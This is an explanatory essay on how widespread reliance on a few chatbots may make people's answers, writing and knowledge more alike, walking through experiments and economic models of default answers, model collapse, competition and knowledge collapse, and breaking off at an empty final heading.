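# Homogenisation of answers as AI tools become default sources

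## What the worry is and why sameness can be costly

Homogenisation happens when the answers, texts or ideas that different people produce or accept become more alike. The term is now used mostly in discussions of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Huge numbers of people put their questions to just a few of these systems. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have asked whether those people end up with much the same answers, and what a society would lose if they did.

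In a small experiment, Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung asked participants to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, some with ChatGPT and some without. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch later reanalysed the data. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a notice from a research centre at the Wharton business school, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts, while the ideas from people who worked without it were all different. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The participants used an early ChatGPT, so the exact percentage may not carry over to current models. The problem is hard for individual users to notice because each of the nine had a workable toy with a pleasant name, and the repetition appears only when somebody compares the answers. Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* describes the concern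 that every suggestion may score well on its own while too many people end up thinking alike.

The potential scale is large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. That total may include some people more than once, because OpenAI's earlier counting method treated separate accounts and browser cookies as separate users (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). Surveys avoid this problem. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024 (cited in Felix Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026). A larger share, 57%, had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine, so AI-generated answers also reach people who never open a chatbot.

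*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information and six in ten read AI summaries in search results. This use is concentrated in a few systems. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Google's Gemini and 17% use Microsoft's Copilot. The concentration extends beyond English, since more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

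### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about homogenisation tend to claim together that answers are becoming more alike, that the shared answer is merely good enough, and that the expertise behind better answers is declining. Any of these three claims can be true without the others.

Sameness, poor quality and loss of skill are separate problems. If a million pupils ask for the capital of Australia and all of them read "Canberra", their answers are identical and correct. If a thousand people ask for a birthday poem, they could receive a thousand different poems that are all forgettable. A translator who hands every job to a machine may lose the skill of translating through lack of practice, even if the machine's work is varied and excellent. The nine Breeze Castles are evidence of convergence, but they don't show whether the castle is a poor toy or whether the nine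 inventors became worse at inventing.

Much of the argument depends on the default answer, meaning what an AI tool returns when the user tells it little or nothing about their needs or tastes. Somebody who types "suggest a name for my bakery" will get the default answer, but will probably get a different one if they add that the bakery occupies an old fire station, that two sisters run it and that they dislike puns. Default answers matter only to the extent that people accept them.

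In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon challenged the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action ranks highest. Simon thought that real people more often "satisfice". They set a threshold, which he called an aspiration level, and look at alternatives until one reaches it. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* gives the example of a shopper who examines products one at a time and stops at the first satisfactory one. In this sense, a good-enough answer is one that meets the user's threshold and ends the search, even if a better one could be found.

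Satisficing need not be lazy or foolish. The blog essay *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) argues that gathering more information may take more effort than the decision is worth. This is obvious when choosing a restaurant, less obvious when choosing a university, and perhaps unconvincing when lives are at stake. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research and distinguished instead between risk and uncertainty. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, roughly where a person knows the possible outcomes and their odds, but it can do very well under uncertainty, where the person lacks that knowledge.

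People who satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough, can still make different choices if they start in different places, just as shoppers who start in different streets stop at different shops. A shared default gives them the same starting point, so people with quite different tastes see the same option first, and they all stop there if it passes all their thresholds. The reasons people give for using AI suggest that many are inclined to stop early. In the survey that Felix Simon describes, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason, and only 21% said that they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. But wanting speed doesn't prove that people take whatever comes first.

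Collective diversity is how much the outputs of a group differ from one another, as opposed to how original each one is. It has to be measured separately from the quality of single answers, because a test that scores answers one at a time cannot detect a fall in diversity. Dolan (2026) reports a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which chatbots equalled or beat people on single creative tasks but gave answers very similar to one another's.

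### Where a default answer comes from

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. They first train a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model can then write text of any length by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. This produces a likely continuation, which is not always a useful reply, so developers add a second stage called preference training. People, or models used in their place, compare and rate alternative responses. A separate reward model learns from these ratings to score new responses, and the developers adjust the chatbot to favour responses that score well.

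The default answer thus comes from two sources, the text people have most often written and the responses raters have tended to like. Both may favour the common over the unusual. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that prediction rewards frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones, and that preference training further reduces variety of style.

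### How a group can lose when every member gains

It is natural to think that if a tool improves everybody's answer, it must improve the group's. An identity that Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem shows that this does not follow. Take a group of people who each guess a number. Call the true value θ, a person's guess s, and the average of all the guesses c. Then

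(c − θ)² = average of (s − θ)² − average of (s − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses. Each person's error, s − θ, is the sum of the difference between the guess and the crowd's average, s − c, and the difference between that average and the truth, c − θ. Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(s − c)(c − θ), which averages to zero over the group because guesses above the crowd's average balance those below it. The average individual squared error is therefore the diversity, which is the average of (s − c)², plus the crowd's squared error, (c − θ)². Subtracting the diversity from both sides gives the identity.

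Suppose two people guess the weight of a 10-kilo parcel. One says 6 and the other says 14. Each is off by 4, so the average individual squared error is 16. Their guesses average 10, so the crowd's error is 0. The diversity term is also 16, which cancels the average individual error.

Next, both ask the same chatbot and accept its answer, 12. Each is now off by only 2, a squared error of 4, so each is much more accurate than before. But their average is now 12 too. Diversity has dropped to 0, and the crowd's squared error has risen from 0 to 4.

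A shared source does not always make a crowd less accurate. In the example, the crowd did worse because diversity fell by 16 while average error fell by only 12. Had the two people begun with 12 and 20, both too high, their average would have been 16 and the crowd's error 36. Adopting the chatbot's answer of 12 would then have reduced that error to 4. The damage depends on whether people's mistakes used to cancel out, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that everybody makes.

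The identity also doesn't imply that a group should seek diversity for its own sake. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 22 have a diversity of 100, but their average squared error is 104, and the crowd's squared error is 4, the same as if both people had guessed 12. Two guesses of 10 have no diversity and no error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the related criticism that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem and that some advocates of diversity have misread it.

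*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Page merely rearranged the bias-variance decomposition, a standard result in statistics, and that the lesson people draw from it depends on using squared error. The objection is correct but limited. The exact formula, which subtracts diversity from average individual error, is specific to squared error. But *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) shows that the average answer still does better in expectation than an answer picked at random from the group for any strictly convex measure of distance, which roughly means that each further step from the truth adds more error than the one before.

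Ideas, such as designs for a toy, can't be averaged the way numbers can, so sameness does a different kind of harm. A company that collects nine proposals to pick the best gains nothing from eight of them if all nine are the same.

### When sameness does no harm

When a question has one right answer, it is good for answers to converge on it. Sameness is also useful when people need a common standard and agreeing matters more than which standard they choose, as with units of measurement or which side of the road to drive on. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity makes it harder to coordinate and communicate, and that a standard language can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects.

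When a chatbot polishes a person's writing, it removes cues to the writer's age, gender or politics, which may protect the writer from surveillance or discrimination. But polishing would also hide cues that clinicians use, such as the clipped sentences, repetition and misspellings that can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

The effect of a shared default therefore depends on what people ask. Factual questions usually have a right answer, but research and advice leave far more room for different acceptable answers, which a shared default could displace. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute has surveyed since 2024, 18% of respondents used AI to answer factual questions, 24% to research a topic and 20% to get advice.

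### The case for concern and the opposite expectation

The fullest recent statement of the worry is an opinion article by Sourati and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (March 2026). It argues that models learn from text that over-represents English-speaking, wealthy and Western populations, and that training amplifies what is already common. People then adopt the models' phrasing, framing and ways of reasoning, and their writing becomes training data for later models, which start from a narrower base. The article traces this loop through language, perspective and reasoning. It also argues that chatbots differ from earlier technologies. Readers have to work what a book or a search engine provides into their own thinking, whereas a chatbot supplies the finished reasoning, and users often accept a "good enough" continuation where they might have written their own. Sourati expects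 an effect on people who don't use chatbots as well. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a University of Southern California news article by Grimmett, Sourati describes the pressure to fall in line once many of the people around you speak and think in a certain way.

The article only reviews other researchers' results. Much of its evidence concerns what models write or what people do in a single session, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks studies that follow users over years. They also make a stronger claim than they need when they write that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able. Their source is a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Page, who claim in their title only that diverse groups "can" do so. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* mainly criticises that paper's theorem,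 and offers a rival theorem, under altered assumptions, in which ability trumps diversity. The worry doesn't depend on the stronger claim, since Page's identity is enough to show that a loss of variety can do harm.

People and markets can be expected to reward difference, which would work against the loop. Once the shops are full of Breeze Castles, the next inventor has good reason to make something else. In *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) built a computer model, with no AI in it, that helps show when this should work. Simulated individuals predict whether an outcome will be good or bad. The outcome depends on many attributes, but attending to each one takes effort, so each individual looks at only a few. In one version, everybody who predicts correctly earns the same amount. In another, the correct predictors divide a fixed pot, so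 each earns more when fewer others are right. Separately, the model varies whether individuals learn alone or copy those who earn more.

Crowds were most accurate when their members shared a pot of rewards and learned alone. Individuals were least accurate under the same conditions, because the reward for being right when others were wrong drew them away from the most obvious predictors. Copying made the crowds less accurate.

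When people use chatbots, competition rewards them for being different, while the chatbot makes it very easy to adopt the same answer as everybody else. Which force is stronger probably depends on what the user stands to gain. A novelist or an investor loses money by matching the crowd and will put some effort into avoiding the default answer. A pupil with homework due tomorrow, or a patient asking about a rash, gains nothing from an unusual answer.

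## Economic models of users who settle for the default answer

Simon's shopper stops at a satisfactory product because looking further takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) reaches a similar result by modelling users who are much closer to the "economic man" Simon criticised. These users know exactly what they want, understand how the AI works and never miscalculate. Many still accept the default answer because explaining what they want takes effort and the default is close enough.

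The model deals only with differences in taste, so the AI and the user are both assumed to do competent work. For example, people writing wedding speeches might differ only in how funny they want the speech to be. Their preferred amounts of humour are assumed to follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The AI has learned this curve accurately from its training, but it has no information about a particular user until that user supplies some.

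A one-line request conveys almost nothing. A long prompt with examples and several rounds of corrections conveys a lot. Castro and colleagues treat the whole exchange as one noisy message centred on the user's true preference, and the AI averages that message with what people in general want:

output = (1 − w) × message + w × μ

If the noise in the message has standard deviation v, the weight is w = v² / (v² + σ²). A user who conveys nothing has w = 1 and receives μ, the default answer. As the message becomes more precise, w approaches 0.

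For a user whose preference lies a distance d from the average, the expected mismatch (the squared gap between the speech they get and the one they wanted) is

mismatch = w²d² + w(1 − w)σ²

The first term is the pull towards the average and the second is noise left over from the message. Against this the user sets the cost of communicating:

effort = (λ/2) × ln(1/w)

Here λ is the weight on effort, which is high when the tool is awkward or the user is in a hurry. The logarithm comes from information theory and measures how much the message narrows down the user's preference. It is zero when w = 1 and grows without limit as w approaches 0, so conveying a preference exactly would take infinite effort. The user either picks the w that minimises mismatch plus effort or writes the speech alone, which gives a perfect match for a fixed amount of effort, Γ.

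### Four wedding speeches

Set σ, λ and Γ all equal to 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple but doesn't reflect any measurement. The formulas then give these results for four people:

| User | Distance from average | What they do | Mismatch | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.3 | Accepts the default | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.85 | Accepts the default | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
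| Carla | 1.2 | Explains, gets a compromise | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Dev | 2 | Writes alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ada has almost nothing to gain from explaining what she wants. Ben wants a noticeably different speech. Explaining enough to lower w to 0.5 would reduce his mismatch from 0.72 to 0.43, but the effort would add 0.35. The total of 0.78 is higher than his original 0.72, so he keeps the default. Carla's mismatch would be 1.44 if she kept the default, so she explains, although on average her speech still lands at 0.75 on the scale when she wanted 1.2. Dev's lowest total with the AI would be 1.12, so he writes his own speech.

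Ben gets the answer furthest from what he wanted, even though Carla and Dev have more unusual tastes. The mismatch is largest just below the distance at which people start to explain themselves. When λ is at least σ², that distance is given by d² = σ²/2 + λ/4, so d is about 0.87 here. People like Ben are hard to spot because they have made a sensible choice and have no strong reason to complain.

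If tastes follow a bell curve, 61% of people fall inside that limit and produce equally funny speeches. Another 24% tell the AI what they prefer, and 15% write without it. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs always vary less than tastes do, and that the loss of variety grows with λ. Tools that remember a user's preferences or make corrections easy should therefore reduce homogenisation.

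The share of people who write alone is very sensitive to Γ. When Γ is 1.4, as in Castro and colleagues' illustration, only people more than about four standard deviations from the average write alone, or roughly one in 20,000.

The AI may also be wrong about what people want. If its default answer leans to one side politically, users who accept it get the full slant, and those who explain what they want correct only part of it. If training has led the AI to underestimate how much tastes vary, people with unusual tastes are worse off, while those who would have taken the default anyway gain almost nothing. In some conditions, including when everyone uses the AI and explaining what they want takes a lot of effort, users would be better off on average with an AI whose training exaggerated the variety of people's tastes.

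These results depend on the assumptions that users have fixed tastes and calculate perfectly. Someone who has never given a wedding speech may not know how funny it should be until they read a draft, and may then adopt the draft's level of humour. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that AI output could reshape preferences in this way, which would compound the effect. Ben would then lose his original preference, so his speech would match his taste even as speeches became more alike. Real users also misjudge how much a few more words would help, so they could accept AI answers too often or too rarely. Only experiments on how people treat those answers can show which.

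### When the speeches train the next AI

So far the AI's picture of people's tastes has been accurate. Castro and colleagues next suppose that each AI's picture comes from the previous generation's outputs. Since most of the speeches came from the default, the new AI's picture contains less variety than people want, and it gives less weight to a message that asks for something unusual. As a rough illustration, when σ = 1, the AI gives a message with noise v = 1 a weight of one half. If the spread in the AI's picture narrows to σ = 0.5, the same message gets a weight of only one fifth. Carla now has to work harder for the same compromise, and at some point she stops trying and accepts the default speech, which then goes into the next round of training. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenisation "death spiral".

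Whether outputs become identical depends on the people with the most unusual tastes. If everyone uses the AI and nobody's preference lies more than some distance B from the average, all outputs collapse to a single point after a finite number of rounds. (The proof also requires a symmetric spread of tastes, with no cluster of people at exactly the same point.) A person loses at most B² by accepting the default, but the effort needed to steer the AI away from it grows without limit as the AI's range narrows. Once that effort exceeds the possible loss, even the person with the most unusual taste accepts the default.

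If tastes have no outer limit, someone will always find the default so bad that explaining what they want is worth the trouble. Outputs then never collapse completely in a finite number of rounds, though their variance may still shrink towards zero. Castro and colleagues believe that this happens when tastes follow a bell curve, but have not proved it. Simulations can't settle the matter because they have to cut off the curve's tails, which makes tastes bounded.

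Because some people work alone, the variance of outputs always stays above a positive floor if Γ is finite. In the simulations, the variance falls and rises in cycles. The AI's outputs narrow until people like Dev stop using it. Their speeches then bring variety back into the training data, the next AI serves them well enough that they return, and the narrowing begins again.

This safeguard only works if people can still do the task themselves. If those with unusual tastes lose the skill, working alone becomes harder for them and they stop replenishing the training data. Commercial pressure may also weaken the safeguard. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), a model of creators who earn money on a platform, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand once everyone has access to AI.

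The spiral resembles model collapse, the loss of rare content when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term, trained a language model on its own output for nine generations. When they gave it a text about the architecture of church towers, it produced a list of jackrabbits. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate, because each generation learns from a finite sample and can't learn the rare items missing from it. The spiral that Castro and colleagues describe arises even with a perfect AI, because users decide that explaining themselves isn't worth the effort.

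In both cases, keeping human work in the training data helps. Castro and colleagues cite research in which models avoided collapse when synthetic text was added to the original human text rather than replacing it. Their own simulations suggest that the kind of human work matters more than the amount. When they added work from the most unusual 1% of people to each round of training, the variance of outputs settled at 0.57, compared with 1 for people's tastes. When they added work from the half of the population closest to the average, it settled at 0.05, because the AI already produced plenty of similar work.

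A rival model casts some doubt on the spiral. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes authors whose writing settles into a mixture of their own preferred style and the style of a shared AI. If every author gives the AI's style the same fixed weight, differences between authors shrink and then stop shrinking. Retraining the AI on their writing moves the common centre but leaves the authors as far apart as before. When the AI becomes less responsive, Carla gives up, whereas an author in the rival model keeps mixing in the same share of their own style. Neither paper measures which of them real users resemble, so the spiral is a possibility that follows from one plausible assumption about effort.

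### When each user gains and the group loses

Ada and Ben choose what is best for themselves, and the narrowing is a side effect. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines how such side effects affect the quality of work. In its model, people collaborate in pairs, and each person can do their share by hand, give it to an AI or do nothing.

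In one of the paper's numerical examples, a share of the work done by hand costs its maker 2 and is worth 2.25 to each partner. A share done with AI costs 1.5 and is at first worth the same to each partner, but as more people use AI, model collapse makes the AI's work worse. If everybody used AI, a share would be worth only 1.25 to each partner.

Before the AI arrives, everyone works by hand and gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. The first people to switch save 0.5 in effort and lose nothing. As others follow, the AI's work gets worse, and switching stops when half the population uses it. A share done with AI is then worth 1.75 to each partner, 0.5 less than one done by hand. This loss cancels the effort saved, so nobody has a reason to switch in either direction. But the drop in quality also leaves the other partner 0.5 worse off, with no effort saved in return. Since half of all partners use AI,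 the average person loses 0.25 and ends up with 2.25.

Baumann and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any task that people would have done without AI, average welfare is lower than it was before AI existed if the population settles into a stable mix of work done with and without AI. The proof doesn't require quality to fall linearly.

They conclude that society would be better off without generative AI for such tasks, but their formulas support only the narrower claim that the harm comes from overuse, which people have no self-interested reason to avoid. With the same numbers, average welfare would peak at about 2.53 if one person in eight used the AI, slightly above the 2.5 without it.

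The result also reverses for tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as routine summaries of recorded conversations. If doing a share by hand costs 2 but is worth only 1.75 to each partner, nobody does it and welfare is zero. Introducing the AI raises welfare to about 0.38, even with the same rate of model collapse. Baumann and colleagues worry that people who get used to AI for such chores will also use it for work where it does harm.

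The model's conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that a person's work is always at least as good as the AI's, which is false for anyone who writes worse than a chatbot. The second is the speed of the decline, which Baumann and colleagues chose rather than estimated. If full adoption cut the value of a share by only 0.2, everyone in the example would switch and end up 0.1 better off. Developers could plausibly keep the decline that small by filtering AI text out of their training data.

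### What competition does

These models include no reward for being different from other people. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that many markets do reward difference, and that this will limit homogenisation.

Suppose two players each have to give one answer. The best answer is worth 1 and the next best is worth 0.6, but a player scores only if the other gives a different answer. Someone playing alone would always choose the best one. With a rival who chooses it with probability p, the best answer scores on average 1 − p, because it pays only when the rival has chosen the other. The second answer scores 0.6p. If one of these were higher, both players would move towards it, so in equilibrium they are equal:

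1 − p = 0.6p, which gives p = 0.625

Competition has reduced the probability of the obvious answer from 1 to 0.625. The players' combined score would be highest at 0.5, where they are most likely to differ, so they would benefit from a further reduction. An audience may want both answers to exist but care more about having the better one. If the audience gets the value of every answer that at least one player gives, its optimum is also 0.625. Raghavan uses this audience standard for markets with such fierce competition, and proves that equilibrium and optimum always coincide when matching answers score nothing.

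The audience does lose out when competition is milder. If players who give the same answer split its value, the best answer scores 1 − p/2 on average and the second scores 0.6 × (1 + p)/2. The equilibrium therefore rises to p = 0.875, while the audience's optimum stays at 0.625. The audience gets answers worth 1.125 on average, when it could have had 1.225. Players choose the best answer too often because a duplicate still earns them half its value, although it adds nothing for the audience. In Raghavan's own example, with answers worth 3 and 2, the equilibrium is 0.8 and the optimum is 0.6.

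The theorems extend this to any number of players and answers. More players or harsher penalties for matching make equilibria more diverse. Equilibria are never more diverse than the social optimum, but even the worst one achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

Raghavan also assumes that all the players want the same thing, and that rewording a request can change how evenly a tool spreads probability across the possible answers but not the order in which it ranks them. Without some limit on what rewording can do, two users of the same tool could get completely different answers whenever they liked, and there would be no homogenisation to explain.

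### Language models play Scattergories

Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Six small open language models generated answers for 25 combinations of letter and category, and a seventh judged whether the answers were valid. The simulated players could adjust the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often when it is raised. In the main results, players with matching answers shared the point instead of scoring nothing.

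The equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players but never exceeded the best temperature for the group. The group's loss was small, well within the theorem's limit.

Competition also changed which model was best. With a single player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough players, Phi-3.5 did better, and most players given a choice between the two would pick it. At high temperatures, Llama's extra variety came largely from invalid answers, while Phi-3.5 could produce many different valid ones. The models were small even when Raghavan tested them, so we can infer little about current chatbots from the ranking itself.

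Raghavan then compared the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of changing the tool. Each model received eleven prompts at three temperatures, which made 33 settings per model. Some of the prompts asked for creative answers that nobody else would think of. Raghavan measured the distance between two settings as the amount of probability that would have to move for both to rank the answers in the same order. Settings of the same model were much closer together than settings of different models. Given only these distances, a standard clustering program sorted the settings into six groups that matched the six models exactly.

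A player who wants to stand out would therefore gain more by switching tools than by rewording the request. This may not hold for someone who adds real information, as Carla does when she describes the speech she wants. Raghavan varied the wording and the examples but included no personal details, and says more elaborate prompts could produce larger differences.

A second test, in which four image generators competed to match real app icons, gave similar results. As more players took part, they spread across more of the generators and the pictures became less alike. The generator that came closest to the target on average did not take the whole market.

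These tests let the players choose a setting or a tool, but the language models did not have to work out for themselves how to be different. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name any city, and rewarded some of them for giving a different answer from their partner. Two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of the same model. The models responded to the reward, and often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but copies of one model tend to produce the same one. They matched less often when told to list many valid answers and pick one at random. Pairing different models also reduced the matches, which supports Raghavan's advice to switch tools.

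### Markets that reward fitting in

Competition reduces homogenisation only when people are worse off for producing the same thing as others. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. It makes no difference to a teacher if a colleague at another school sets the same problems, so there is no pressure to vary them. But once some teachers publish their solutions online, pupils elsewhere can copy them, and every teacher has a reason to set different problems.

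The developers of AI tools may not supply much variety either. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models companies competing for places in public rankings, and shows that those with similar ways of turning investment into performance can end up building similar models. Switching tools would then do less to vary the answers users get.

Thejaswi and colleagues extend their model to settings where conforming benefits individual authors, who choose how far to adopt the AI's style. Standard prose is easier to read and may please reviewers. An author who sounds different makes the whole body of writing more varied, but most of that benefit goes to other people, so authors conform more than would be best for everyone. The resulting loss of welfare has no upper limit across all cases, whereas players in Raghavan's model lose at most half of the possible welfare. The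 loss is largest when people value being distinct from one another much more than they value staying true to their own style.

The same piece of work may be rewarded for original ideas but not for original phrasing. That would fit the field evidence in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), where submissions grew more alike in syntax but showed no comparable narrowing in meaning.

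## Economic models of how shared knowledge and expertise wear away

The models described so far treat people's abilities as fixed. In them, Dev can always write his own speech, however many years he has left the job to an AI. Other economists have dropped this assumption and asked what happens to a community's knowledge when its members no longer need to learn.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, brought the term "knowledge collapse" into this debate to describe a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, together with a narrowing of what they think is worth looking for. The second narrowing matters because an archive is effectively lost if everybody considers it a waste of time.

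Peterson's simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Each of 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay for an AI sample that always comes from near the middle, or do neither. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more the closer their sample brings public knowledge to the true curve, so neglected ideas become more valuable and some people have a reason to look for them. This incentive didn't stop public knowledge from narrowing. Its distance from the true curve, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price.

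These figures depend on two of Peterson's assumptions. The first is that each new generation treats existing public knowledge as the full range of knowledge. Without this, the edges still get thinner, but the loss doesn't grow over time. The second is that the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle. When the cut-off is two standard deviations, the effect is minimal.

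### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a more drastic process, in which a community can lose all its useful general knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everybody, while context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing on its own, because a doctor who has recorded every symptom but doesn't understand the disease still can't treat it.

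People usually acquire knowledge for their own problems and knowledge useful to others through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system and also learns something that could help other engineers. The engineer benefits from the repair, but the wider lesson mostly benefits strangers, and one person's contribution to shared knowledge is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call such a benefit an externality.

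Acemoglu and colleagues focus mainly on agentic AI, which gives advice tailored to one person's case or acts on that person's behalf. When an AI fixes a bug for an engineer, the engineer has less reason to investigate it, and the community loses what the engineer would have learned.

### Following the stock of knowledge over time

In the simplest version of the model, a decision earns 1 if a person judges both the general situation and their own case correctly, and otherwise earns nothing. X is the precision of general knowledge, defined as 1 divided by the variance of the remaining error. Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own case. G(X) is the probability that an estimate with precision X falls within one unit of the truth. The person's expected payoff is

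payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α, where Y = b + r × e + A

Here e is effort, and e^α / α is its cost. The person starts with knowledge b about their own case, each unit of effort adds r, and the AI's advice adds A, its accuracy. People raise their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

e^(α − 1) = r × G(X) × g(Y)

g is the slope of G, and G flattens as precision grows. The right-hand side rises with X, because studying your own case is more useful when you understand the general situation. It falls as A rises, because someone who already has good advice gains little by adding to it.

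The stock of general knowledge then changes according to

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + K × e) + D

K combines how much each person's effort reveals about the general situation with how many people pool their findings. D is how fast the world changes, for example through new diseases. Keeping the old textbooks doesn't prevent the loss of shared knowledge, because they don't describe the new diseases.

As an illustration, set α = 1.2, r = 3, b = 0.5, K = 60 and D = 0.25. These values are not based on measurements. Without AI, effort settles at 0.155, general knowledge at 3.02 and the payoff at 0.53. An AI then arrives in period 1, with an accuracy of either 0.5 or 1.5:

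| Period | X, A = 0.5 | Effort | Payoff | X, A = 1.5 | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 0.057 | 0.63 | 3.02 | 0.0019 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 0.052 | 0.61 | 1.76 | 0.0010 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.0006 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.049 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0004 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 0.049 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.0003 | 0.53 |

With the moderately accurate AI, effort in period 1 adds 60 × 0.057, or about 3.44, to the stock of 3.02, bringing it to 6.46. The inverse, 1/6.46, is 0.155. Adding 0.25 for changes in the world gives 0.405, so the next period starts with a stock of 1/0.405, or 2.47. The stock soon settles at about 2.26. People know less about the general situation than they did before AI, but they are better off because they get good advice and spend less effort.

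With the highly accurate AI, the payoff jumps to 0.77 at first, but people almost stop learning and the stock shrinks each period. By period 5 the payoff is back to its level before AI, and it keeps falling. Each period represents a new cohort of people and has no specified length in years.

### Why knowledge can collapse

At an accuracy of 0.5, general knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a tipping level between that level and zero, and falls to zero if it starts below. Above the tipping level, people know enough for learning to be worthwhile, and their learning maintains the stock of knowledge. Below it, people learn too little to keep up with changes in the world, which makes learning even less worthwhile.

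The tipping level rises with accuracy. In the example, it is about 0.05 when A is 0.75, and 0.35 when A is 0.9. When A is just above 0.9, the high level and the tipping level meet and disappear. Beyond this threshold, knowledge declines towards zero wherever it starts, as in the right half of the table.

In the collapsed state, the AI still gives accurate advice about each person's case, but people lack the general knowledge to use it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, also expect the advice to deteriorate, and treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction. That may happen in reality, but it isn't part of the equations, where A stays constant.

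The trap exists only if people cut their effort sharply when learning becomes less rewarding. The elasticity of effort is the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for it changes by 1%. In the model it equals 1/(α − 1), and it must be above 4 for a trap to exist. If a very small stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of what it was. With an elasticity of 3, actual effort falls only to about 35% of what it was, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, as in the example, effort falls to 18% and the stock shrinks further.

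If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but doesn't cause a sudden collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity. They cite falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but those declines don't show whether it is 1 or 10. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to vary widely between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they probably won't stop learning just because AI answers well. Someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work has no such reason to keep learning.

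The result also depends on how closely the two kinds of learning are linked. If people can solve their own problems while contributing less to general knowledge, or contribute to it with little extra work, their private effort matters less to others. Acemoglu and colleagues represent this link with an exponent β, which is 1 in the basic model and 0 when private effort has no effect on general knowledge. A trap requires an elasticity above 4/β, which is 8 when β = 0.5.

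### People who would keep learning

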